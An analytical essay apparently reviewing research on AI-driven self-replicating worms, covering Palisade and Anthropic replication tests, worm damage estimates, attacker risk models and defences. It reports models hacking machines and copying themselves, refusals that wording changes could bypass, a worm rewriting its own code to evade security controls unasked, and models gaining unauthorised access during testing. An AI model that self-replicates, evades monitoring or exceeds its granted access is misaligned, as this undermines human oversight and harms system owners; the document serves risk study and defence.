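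Guan and colleagues reply to such doubts by distinguishing their prototype from the type of threat it represents. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, because a stealthy worm would have been more dangerous to create and was not needed to answer their question. They also point out that most real attacks use known flaws and careless settings, as theirs did. This is a good defence of the claim that adaptive worms are possible, but it does not help much in estimating what share of a real country's hosts one could infect.

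### A model that copies itself

A month before the Toronto paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model could break into a machine, copy itself there and start running. The researchers work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In each run, they told an agent to break into a named web application, find a login for the machine behind it and set up a working model on that machine. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

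They ran more than 1,000 trials with four applications, each with a different flaw. The results below are for the first application:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
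| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well a strong model can carry out the task, but not self-copying. Excluding refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. With refusals counted, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 7% of its runs. An attacker could probably get around the refusals, since Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and sensitive to the wording of the task.

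In the tests by Air and colleagues, breaking into a target was usually easier than producing a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only nine. For the Toronto worm, breaking in was harder than copying, largely because the two tests were designed differently. Guan and colleagues had built tools to handle most of the copying, while Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and simpler targets.

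Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had captured and launched new attacks from them, and 9% of those attacks produced a second copy. At the next step the rate was 6%. If each stage allowed only one attempt and the stages were independent, a chain of three infections would succeed about once in 900 tries, though a worm that could retry would do much better.

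In another test the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which attacked the third, and so on. The chain reached the last machine in two hours and 41 minutes with no further human help. Each target had a different flaw, so one fixed exploit would not have been enough. But all four machines ran Ubuntu and exposed the same two services, so the platforms hardly varied. The test was also a single successful chain, so it does not measure how often such chains fail.

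### Objections to the Palisade test

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told Futurism in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the researchers had planted the flaws for the models to find, and he compared the test environments to soft jelly. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that the models are very large and that moving one between machines creates traffic defenders might notice. These experts were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI that spreads by itself.

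Air and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and contained login details that real web applications rarely expose. The instructions named the target, so the agents did not have to search for victims. Air and colleagues answer that their main contribution is the copying stage, and that other research already shows models getting better at break-ins. They also argue that large transfers are routine where there are many GPUs, and that their agents moved the files in several ways, which would make the traffic harder to recognise.

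The first answer is fair, but it leaves open how many hosts such a worm could find. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable machines that have suitable GPUs and a flaw the model can exploit. Palisade has also published a simulator of a wider outbreak. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains, the simulator assumes that agents could hack and spread in the real world as well as they did in the tests. Its results are therefore not evidence that they could.

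The Decoder also notes that Palisade tested whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. This distinction is important when assessing the risk of AI systems escaping on their own, but much less so for a worm that somebody releases deliberately, because its author would tell it to spread.

### Cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 warning about smart devices came from research by two of its staff. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a worm could run its model on household gadgets. They connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 model across them because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language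 model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 100-word plan would take five to six minutes.

In another of their tests, a model with nine billion parameters tried to get an AI model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. Mirai's creators had to prepare a version for each type of processor, and a model that can work out the installation itself removes some of that work. However, the test covered only setting up a model on a device, and a worm would have to break into the device first.

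Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation completed the setup 45% of the time, and later generations up to 84%. If notes also helped with break-ins, an adaptive worm would break into each kind of device more easily after its first success on that kind. As in the older argument for diversity, a network with many devices of a few types would then be easier to infect than one where every device was different.

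Zhou and Freeman tested whether a worm could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They started it on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

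All eight devices had a debug port, a connection meant for developers, that required no password, so a conventional worm could have entered all of them the same way. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 could manage the rest of the process, but not whether differences between devices would have kept the worm out. GLM-5.2 is also larger than the models that Zhou and Freeman consider for cheap devices. They demonstrated a small model running on cheap hardware and a larger one spreading between simulated devices, but they did not demonstrate a single model doing both.

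Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. They estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tasks by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to be difficult to shut down because it would have no central point. Results from Air and colleagues give some support to the expectation of quick progress, since success on their task rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. But past improvement on a simplified task is a weak basis for predicting when a worm will succeed on real devices, most of which are harder to break into.

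### Whether Anthropic's test was too easy

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's conclusion. Nolan quotes him complaining that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately removed any login from the target machines. He said they had "engineered" the experiment to succeed and still had not shown what the headline suggested.

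His complaint about the instructions is the weakest of the three, since a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. The missing login is a much more serious problem, because diversity is supposed to make it harder to get into an unfamiliar machine, and the spreading test left that step out. The devices that Mirai infected were almost as open as the test machines, so the test is not an absurd starting point, but Mirai got into them without any AI.

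Zhou and Freeman describe their evaluations as simplified. Saxton quotes them acknowledging that the open port makes the results an upper bound and saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Given these caveats, the disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a forecast.

Saxton also ran a very small model at home, a version of Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, on the inexpensive computer that controls his lights. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. His model was far smaller than any that Anthropic tested, so the mistake is weak evidence about theirs, but it illustrates how unreliable a model can be when it has to fit on a single cheap device.

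### Outside the laboratory

In May 2026 O'Reilly told Futurism that, as far as he knew, nobody had released a worm that ran on its own local language model. AI agents have broken into real systems, however. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of the company's models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was supposed to be closed, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left it connected to the internet. These models, like the agents in the PaperCut attack, got into systems that no researcher had deliberately made vulnerable, but neither case involved a program that copied itself from victim to victim.

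Outsiders can check the Palisade results more easily than the Toronto ones. Air and colleagues published their test environment, prompts and records of individual runs. Guan and colleagues plan to release the FakeCorp network but will share their worm only with vetted researchers. That is a sensible precaution with a working worm, but it means another team may have to build its own to measure how much a mixed network slows a worm down.

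## From hosts reached to damage done

Conficker infected about ten million machines, but its operators never used them for a significant attack. NotPetya infected fewer than a tenth as many and did roughly $10 billion of damage. The difference is the average harm per host, which depends on what the worm does to each machine, who owns the machine and how long it stays out of use.

### What makes an infection expensive

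Damage depends most on the payload. Halstead and Righetti class only four of the 17 major worms they reviewed as data-damaging, meaning that the worm wipes, encrypts or corrupts files. These are ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. Most of the others clogged networks, sent spam or collected machines for later attacks. A clogged network usually recovers once the traffic stops, but damaged files may be lost for good.

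Backups limit the loss if the worm cannot reach them. A program with an ordinary user's privileges can encrypt that user's files, but it typically needs an administrator's privileges to destroy backups. NotPetya gained the highest privileges Windows has and corrupted the records a computer needs to start up and find its files. It nearly wiped all the data of the shipping company Maersk. One of the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network, located in Ghana, survived because a blackout had disconnected it shortly before the attack.

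Most of the cost of a worm comes from the time machines are out of use. Halstead and Righetti summarise a 2019 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's in which a worm causes $59 billion of direct losses. These consist of $50 billion in lost production and consumption, $8 billion for cleaning the machines and $1 billion in ransoms.

Downtime can make damage grow faster than the number of infections, because owners compete for the same technicians and spare parts. Suppose a country can restore r machines a day and each machine costs its owner d dollars for every day it is out of use. If a worm disables N machines, the average machine waits N/2r days, so:

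loss from waiting = d × N² / 2r

If a million machines can be repaired each day and each disabled machine costs $100 a day, ten million disabled machines would cost $5 billion. A hundred million would cost $500 billion, a hundred times as much. If diversity halved the number of disabled machines, it would cut the loss by three-quarters.

Halstead and Righetti expect clean-up costs to grow more slowly than infections, because technicians can reuse a method that works. They also point out that a company may have to shut down once about 10% of its systems are infected, so infecting the other 90% adds much less damage. Both effects lower the cost per machine in a very large outbreak. The net effect depends on whether one repair method works everywhere and whether the people who need it can still communicate.

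If a partial infection can stop a whole firm, the damage also depends on how the different systems are distributed among firms. For example, a worm might be able to infect half of all the computers in 100 firms with 100 computers each. If every firm runs an even mixture of two systems, the worm infects 50 computers in each and may stop all 100 firms. If each firm runs a single system and half of the firms choose the vulnerable one, the worm infects the same total number of computers but stops only 50 firms. A mixed firm can keep operating, however, if it can do its essential work on its uninfected computers.

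Society also loses less when the victims have competitors. A customer who cannot buy from one shop can go to another, so the second shop gains part of what the first loses. This offset shrinks as more of an industry fails at once.

### The cost of WannaCry and NotPetya

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method. Its researchers identified eight firms outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, that had reported $1.8 billion in losses. By comparing those firms' customers with similar companies, they estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The $9.1 billion total may be too high, because competitors gained some of the lost business and some sales were only delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every victim in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections were.

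Halstead and Righetti base a rougher calculation on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, or about $1,100 for each of roughly 500,000 infected machines. After adjusting for income in other countries, they reach a global total of $2.6 billion. They trust this less than the academic study and settle on about $10 billion, or roughly $17,000 per infection.

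The damage per infection varied greatly with the victims' location. Dividing the $9.1 billion by the roughly 170,000 infections outside Ukraine gives around $55,000 each, some 50 times the Ukrainian figure. The two numbers come from different methods, and only the larger one includes losses to customers, so the true gap is probably smaller. Counting in dollars also understates the harm to people in poorer countries, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge.

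The WannaCry estimate is weaker. At NotPetya's cost per infection, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. They scaled up their lower figure of $1 billion from an estimate that the worm cost English hospitals about £6 million. Another way of scaling up from English health-service costs gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion. They have little confidence in any of these figures, but think $1 billion to $4 billion is credible.

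### How $1 billion becomes $100 billion

WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when the kill switch stopped it. Halstead and Righetti calculated that if it had kept doubling and no machine had been patched, it would have infected 24 million computers and done $210 billion of damage after eight more hours. After 13 hours, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers then running Windows 8 or older, causing $3.9 trillion of damage.

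They think the larger figures are too high. A worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of new hosts. Owners also disconnect machines, and damage does not rise in proportion to infections. An attacker could make disconnection less effective by delaying the payload until the worm had spread widely, though that would make the worm harder to write.

Two other calculations extrapolate from NotPetya's effect on Ukraine to the whole world. The first applies Ukraine's loss of 0.5% of output to the world economy, which gives $408 billion. The second starts from a Ukrainian official's statement that 5% of the country's computers were beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti mistakenly put the cost of losing the same share worldwide at $25 billion, but 100 million computers at their assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion. Neither the $25 billion nor the $50 billion includes lost business.

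All of these worst cases assume widely shared software. The WannaCry case assumes old versions of Windows, which ran on about 20% of the world's two billion computers. Microsoft knew of no infected Windows 10 machine, so differences between versions of one product would still have protected many owners. The figures from Ukraine depend on a different monoculture, because NotPetya entered through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. No accounting program is that common worldwide, but Halstead and Righetti argue that NotPetya could still have spread globally if it had used its Windows exploit between networks as well as inside them.

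They conclude that worst-case versions of either worm could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. They use a range of about $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today, because newer security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning its neighbours.

### The elite exploit

Halstead and Righetti use the name "elite exploit" for the kind of exploit that they consider the main bottleneck, and define it by four properties:

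- It needs no action by the victim.
- It lets the attacker run any program on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's privileges.
- It works on more than ten million systems.

The last requirement makes monoculture part of the model because it excludes any exploit for a rare product, even one that gives complete control and spreads easily. The Slammer and Code Red exploits do not meet this requirement. Neither does the remote FreeBSD exploit that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote, although it meets the other three.

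However, ten million is only 0.5% of two billion computers, so 200 equally common systems could each have ten million users. Moving from one dominant system to five or ten would therefore reduce the damage each elite exploit could do, but it would not make such exploits impossible.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, and brokers pay $1 million or more for one. The American analysts who wrote the exploit behind WannaCry reportedly spent nearly a year on it. Halstead used an AI model to search Google's records of zero-days used in attacks, and found four from 2020 to 2024 that were probably elite and five from 2025. States or commercial spyware companies were behind nearly all of them.

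Two states released destructive worms within three months of the 2017 leak of American exploits, which supports the idea that exploits are the bottleneck. But anyone could download the same exploits, and no lone hacker is known to have built a comparable worm with them. The rest of the work must also have been difficult, or lone hackers had too little time before people installed the patches.

The model leaves out other ways to reach many machines. Halstead and Righetti mention a worm that combines many weaker exploits for less common software, and one that changes its own code after release, but they study neither. Their estimates therefore apply to worms with a fixed set of exploits. An adaptive worm could infect many small populations, so ten million users of one product would no longer be a natural threshold.

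### Who could attack and who would

The risk model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that an attacker could build a destructive worm by the chance that at least one member would want to release it. If the result for group i is pᵢ, then:

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

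Multiplying their median estimates for the situation without further AI progress gives the last column here:

| Group | Someone would attack if able | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | About 0% | 1% | About 0% |
| Lone professionals | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about ten | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
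| The most capable states | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

The total is about 4% a year. Nearly all of it comes from states, because the people most willing to release a destructive worm cannot build one. Governments that can build one rarely want to release it.

AI could change this by giving lone professionals the missing skill. If their chance of writing an elite exploit rose from 0.1% to 25% and nothing else changed, their row would rise to 1.7% and the total to about 6%. If AI could also do the rest of the work reliably, their row would rise to 21%. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on whether a model that can write such exploits can also build a working worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, since both tasks depend on general coding ability. In their own simulations, where AI can change every group's abilities, expected damage rises by roughly $1 billion to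 $10 billion a year.

The model treats all members of a group as equally capable and has no separate term for how many members there are. That is a serious simplification when there may be 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. If a quarter of them could write elite exploits, there would be thousands of potential attackers. Halstead and Righetti say that, in hindsight, including the number of attackers might have been better.

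### The survey

To test their own judgement, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They invited 33 people, who received about $700 each on average. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a 16-page version of the analysis that left out its probability estimates.

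The survey described a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that leading AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to find suitable flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. The models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

The first wave gave these median answers for 2026:

| | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
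|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled in both groups. Halstead and Righetti say expected damage rose two- to fivefold. These increases are probably more informative than the totals. Losses from the two destructive worms since 2009 average only about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti find the survey's starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible.

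Rare disasters may explain part of the difference. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, even without further AI progress. A 0.1% chance of losing $3 trillion adds $3 billion to expected damage, three times the historical average for all destructive worms. Hardly anyone can tell from experience whether the chance of such a loss is 0.1% or 0.01%.

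The respondents disagreed most about willingness. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a team of about ten experienced hackers would want to release a destructive worm at 4%, but the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Respondents also judged two ways of restricting the models: keeping them private, with safeguards against misuse, or giving selected defenders four months of access before an open release. The median respondent in both groups thought either policy would reduce the risk, but opinions on how much varied widely, and several people doubted that four months was long enough.

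Halstead and Righetti warn that their results are only order-of-magnitude guides. The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the analysis. There were so few experts that a single answer could shift a median. Nobody could check answers about a hypothetical AI result against events, and respondents did not discuss their reasoning with one another. The main risk calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders.

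In the survey, which took place before Mythos Preview, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. Mythos produced 181 working Firefox exploits, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two from the same flaws in several hundred attempts. They do not think their threshold has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they could not rule out that an open-weight version would meet it.

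### Three worst cases compared

Weaver and Paxson's 2004 estimate, *A Worst-Case Worm*, came from a similar exercise. Bekker reported that they assumed a hostile state would employ experienced programmers to attack American businesses and government. According to the newspaper Dawn, the worm would exploit an unpublished flaw, and the estimate covered only direct damage. Bradner (2004), in *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon*, noted that the damage could occur within a few hours.

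Lloyd's assumed a different kind of attack, in which an employee opens an email attachment and the worm spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The mildest and most severe versions appear below with the other estimates.

| | *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) | Worst-case WannaCry | Lloyd's, mildest | Lloyd's, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state | A state | A criminal group | A criminal group |
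| Way in | Unpublished Windows flaw | Windows file-sharing flaw, no kill switch | Email | Email |
| Shared software | Common Windows services | Windows 8 or older, 20% of computers | Systems on 43% of devices | Systems on 97% of devices |
| Computers infected | 50 million in the US | Up to 400 million, probably far fewer | 30 million | About 73 million |
| Payload | Highly destructive | Encrypts files | Encrypts files | Encrypts files and deletes backups |
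| Indirect losses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | $50 billion | About $100 billion | $85 billion | $193 billion |
| Loss per computer | $1,000 | $4,000–17,000 | $2,800 | $2,600 |

The 2004 figure is nearly $90 billion in today's money, so all these totals are within a factor of about two. They agree less than they seem to, because one estimate assumes few infections and another a low cost per computer, and these differences offset each other. Halstead and Righetti also used the Lloyd's scenarios in choosing their own figure, so the two estimates are not independent.

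The total depends on which costs count as additional. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gave Weaver and Paxson's range as $52 billion to $103 billion and asked how much of it would be additional. He wrote that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, and that companies might have budgeted for it. That is a fair objection to counting every reinstallation as a loss, but it doesn't apply to destroyed data or to a whole company stopping work on the same day.

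Lloyd's middle scenario gives a rough idea of how much operating-system diversity limits damage. Its worm only encrypts files, like the one in the mildest scenario, but it can attack operating systems that run 97% of devices instead of 43%. On these assumptions, the number of infected companies doubles to about 500,000 and the loss nearly doubles, from $85 billion to $159 billion.

The loss is this low partly because Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect only about 15% of the machines in a typical affected company, and treated about 40% as the most that was technically feasible. But Halstead and Righetti cite reports that WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, and that NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. Deleting backups also seems to add strangely little to the loss, which is about $315,000 per company in the most severe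 scenario and almost the same in the middle one, where the backups survive.

### Whether any estimate reaches a civilisation-scale catastrophe

Some of these estimated losses would count as catastrophic in AI policy. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion, and OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. But none of the estimates involves a collapse of food, water and power across many countries. A loss of $193 billion is about 0.24% of the world's annual output in 2017, and even the $3.9 trillion calculation, which Halstead and Righetti reject as too high, comes to less than 5%.

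Greater reach alone would not be enough. If a worm infected all two billion computers at the Lloyd's cost of $2,600 each, the loss would be $5.2 trillion, or about 6% of a year's output. At NotPetya's cost of $17,000 each, it would be $34 trillion, or 42%. The second figure is hard to interpret because both costs come from attacks, real or hypothetical, in which most of the world's computers kept working, so companies could buy replacements, customers could find other suppliers, and technicians had electricity and telephones.

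The assumption that recovery starts quickly and gets help from outside would have to change. Suppose a worm disabled power companies, telephone networks and banks at the same time, and each needed the others to restart. Repairs could then take months, and the harm would include deaths from lack of clean water or medical care. In the formula for waiting losses, r would fall as N rose, so the loss would grow even faster than the square of the number of disabled machines.

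Halstead and Righetti do not estimate this possibility. They count only economic losses and leave out attacks that damage physical equipment, which they consider very challenging to carry out. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, for example, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion to mount, including spying and tests on replica machines. Encrypting an electricity company's office computers is much easier than wrecking its generators, and engineers can sometimes run equipment by hand while those computers are offline.

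Guan and colleagues raise the possibility of wider harm in a post quoted by Scientific American. They list drinking water, food, energy, finance and health care among the systems that depend on networked computers, and call the risk "enormous". The quoted passage gives no estimate of how many of these services a worm could stop or for how long. An adaptive worm could make recovery harder if it infected a company's Linux backup servers as well as its Windows laptops, because the company would have fewer working machines to rebuild from.

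## What still limits an adaptive worm, and whether diversity is worth its cost

An adaptive worm needs machines that can run its model and time to work out each attack, and its failed attempts give people a chance to notice it. The Toronto worm took about five days to infect half of a small network, even though every host had a flaw and nobody was watching. Slammer needed only a single 404-byte packet to infect a vulnerable host.

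### Hosts that can run a model

Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of them could run the Toronto worm's model. The true number is probably lower, because part of that revenue came from networking equipment. The world has about two billion computers, so even 20 million GPUs would be only one for every hundred computers. GPUs were much more common in FakeCorp, where five of the 33 hosts represented machines with GPUs.

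Each main run used two GPUs for about 20 copies of the worm. At ten copies per GPU, a worm on ten million hosts would need a million captured GPUs. Most of these chips are in data centres, and they are expensive enough that their owners have good reason to notice unauthorised use. A worm with fewer GPUs could keep spreading, but each copy would wait longer for answers.

Household gadgets add little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, describes Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. A network that large would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, enough to run around 400 copies of the worm at the Toronto ratio. A worm on that many devices would therefore have to reuse old attacks most of the time and reason about new ones only occasionally.

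Attackers may find ways around the shortage. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm could collect API keys from the machines it captures. These keys are passwords that let a program use a company's hosted model. The company could revoke a stolen key, but only after noticing the theft. Small models are also improving, so a model with a given level of skill will be able to run on cheaper hardware.

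Scarce hardware would still make a worm less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did up to 59% better in simulated attacks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of ten million, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model by the think tank IAPS. A worm whose thousands of copies share a few stolen GPUs cannot use 100 million tokens on each target, as an attacker with a data centre can.

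### Three, ten and thirty days

Each target cost the Toronto worm hundreds of calls to its model, for scouting, planning and writing the attack. On cheap devices, Stanciuc reports, each new copy would probably take a day or more. If an adaptive worm starts on N₀ hosts and doubles every two days, then after t days it has infected:

N₀ × 2^(t/2)

Three days would be a fast emergency response. Ten days is close to what Microsoft's managed update service needs, since it forces a restart on day 11, as Xiao and colleagues note. Thirty days is a monthly patch cycle. Assuming that the worm does not run out of hosts, it reaches:

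| Time before a patch or clean-up | Doublings | Starting from one host | Starting from 1,000 hosts | Slammer's time for as many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.5 | 3 | 2,800 | 13 seconds |
| 10 days | 5 | 32 | 32,000 | 43 seconds |
| 30 days | 15 | 33,000 | 33 million | 2 minutes 8 seconds |

A response within ten days limits a worm that started on one machine to a few dozen hosts. No human response could have held Slammer to so few hosts. But an attacker who already controls 1,000 machines skips the first 20 days of growth, so a monthly patch cycle comes far too late.

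Owners can stop the worm's growth if, on average, they clean each infected machine before it infects another. They would have 2.9 days per machine for this worm, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If faster chips or a better model cut it from two days to one, a worm that started on a single host would reach about 1,000 hosts in ten days and, in principle, a billion in 30. A shortage of GPUs would lengthen the doubling time. The Toronto worm grew roughly linearly at first, and a worm that kept growing linearly would infect far fewer hosts than the table shows.

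Slow growth also helps defenders only if they know the worm is spreading. On day ten, 32 infected machines in 32 different companies might go unnoticed.

### Copying a large model

The Toronto worm's model takes up no more than 80 gigabytes, less than the hundreds of gigabytes that the experts quoted by Live Science had in mind when they discussed suspicious traffic. Copying 80 gigabytes takes about 11 minutes on a fast office network and nearly nine hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

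Most hosts would never receive the model, because the worm sends it only to GPU machines, which often receive large files anyway. Zhou and Freeman add that the worm could download the model again from a public website instead of carrying it. That would look like an ordinary download, although the website's operator could block it.

Traffic between household devices is easier to spot, because a television box rarely needs to send gigabytes to one in a stranger's home. According to Stanciuc, internet providers could detect such transfers and quarantine the customers involved.

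Smaller models will weaken this defence. At four bits per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 gigabytes, which would take an hour and a half to transfer over the same home connection. The one-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran at home is only 768 megabytes, though a model that small is far too weak to run a worm.

### Noticing the worm

The Toronto worm was easy to recognise because its copies reported back over unusual network ports, planted login keys on the hosts they captured and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn defenders not to rely on these signs, because a criminal could have the model delete logs, imitate normal traffic and set up hidden channels. Several times the worm rewrote its own code to get past a host's security controls, though nobody had told it to modify itself. Antivirus software that looks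 for known files would probably miss a modified copy.

Failed attacks make a worm easier to detect. The worm needed about three attempts for each new copy, or about 62 to infect 20 hosts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of alerting someone, the worm would have only a 4% chance of infecting all 20 unnoticed. With a better model that never failed, it would need 20 attempts and have a 36% chance. Progress in AI therefore makes a worm harder to detect as well as more successful, even if nobody teaches it to hide.

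Defenders can use AI to watch for intruders too. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 467* that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. The idea has a precedent in Welchia, a 2003 worm that removed Blaster and installed the missing patch but clogged networks as it spread. An agent that only guards its owner's machines avoids that problem. But if millions of companies used the same agent, a flaw in it would expose them all. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how much damage a shared security product can do.

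### Separate zones

A company can divide its network into zones and block most connections between them. Unlike patches and software diversity, this barrier works the same way whether the worm uses a zero-day, an old flaw or a guessed password, because the worm cannot attack a machine it cannot reach.

Suppose a company divides its 1,000 hosts into 20 zones of 50. If each infected zone infects an average of 0.5 other zones, an outbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 zones. This puts an average of at most 100 hosts at risk instead of 1,000. If each infected zone infects more than one other on average, the outbreak can spread to most of the company, and the barriers only delay it.

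The weak points are the machines that have to communicate across zones, such as login servers, backup servers and the tools administrators use to manage everything else. An adaptive worm can attack these like any other host. It can also log in with a stolen password, which is how NotPetya moved between fully patched machines. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend small zones and "zero-trust" designs, in which a machine has to prove who it is and what it may do at every request.

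The worm was not tested on a network divided into zones, so nobody knows how much the zones would slow it. AI models are getting better at moving through networks. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16. Neither could complete a separate simulation of an attack on an industrial network.

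### Why one patch no longer ends an outbreak

A patch for the Windows file-sharing flaw made a computer immune to WannaCry. If every owner had installed it, the worm could not have spread any further. An adaptive worm can look for another flaw when this one is patched.

Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 hosts have at least one flaw the worm can use. The most common flaw is on 150 hosts, but 90 of these also have another usable flaw. Patching the common flaw therefore protects only 60 hosts, and the susceptible share falls from 60% to 54%. If the worm's reproduction number would be 5 if every host were susceptible, the share must fall to 20% before the worm dies out. The company would have to secure 400 of the 600 hosts, and the last of them might each have a different problem, such as an old password or a carelessly written web page, that no software maker can patch.

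Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned hosts. An owner who removes the worm without fixing the weakness that let it in keeps the machine clean for a few days at most.

### Devices that rarely get a patch

The most reliable protection is to have no flaw that the worm can reach, and hosts differ most in this respect. A browser that updates itself will be fixed this month, unlike a factory controller that nobody has touched in five years.

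The machines that run factories, power grids and water systems are a particular concern because they are patched slowly. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with such equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. In most sectors, patching quarterly or less often was normal. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared stopping the machinery. Some older systems will never receive a patch because their makers no longer produce any, so discovering their flaws helps attackers more than owners.

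Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and smart gadgets to the list. Owners of these devices may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period, or for the manufacturer to update the built-in software it controls. For a $55 television box from an unknown brand, the practical remedy may be to unplug it.

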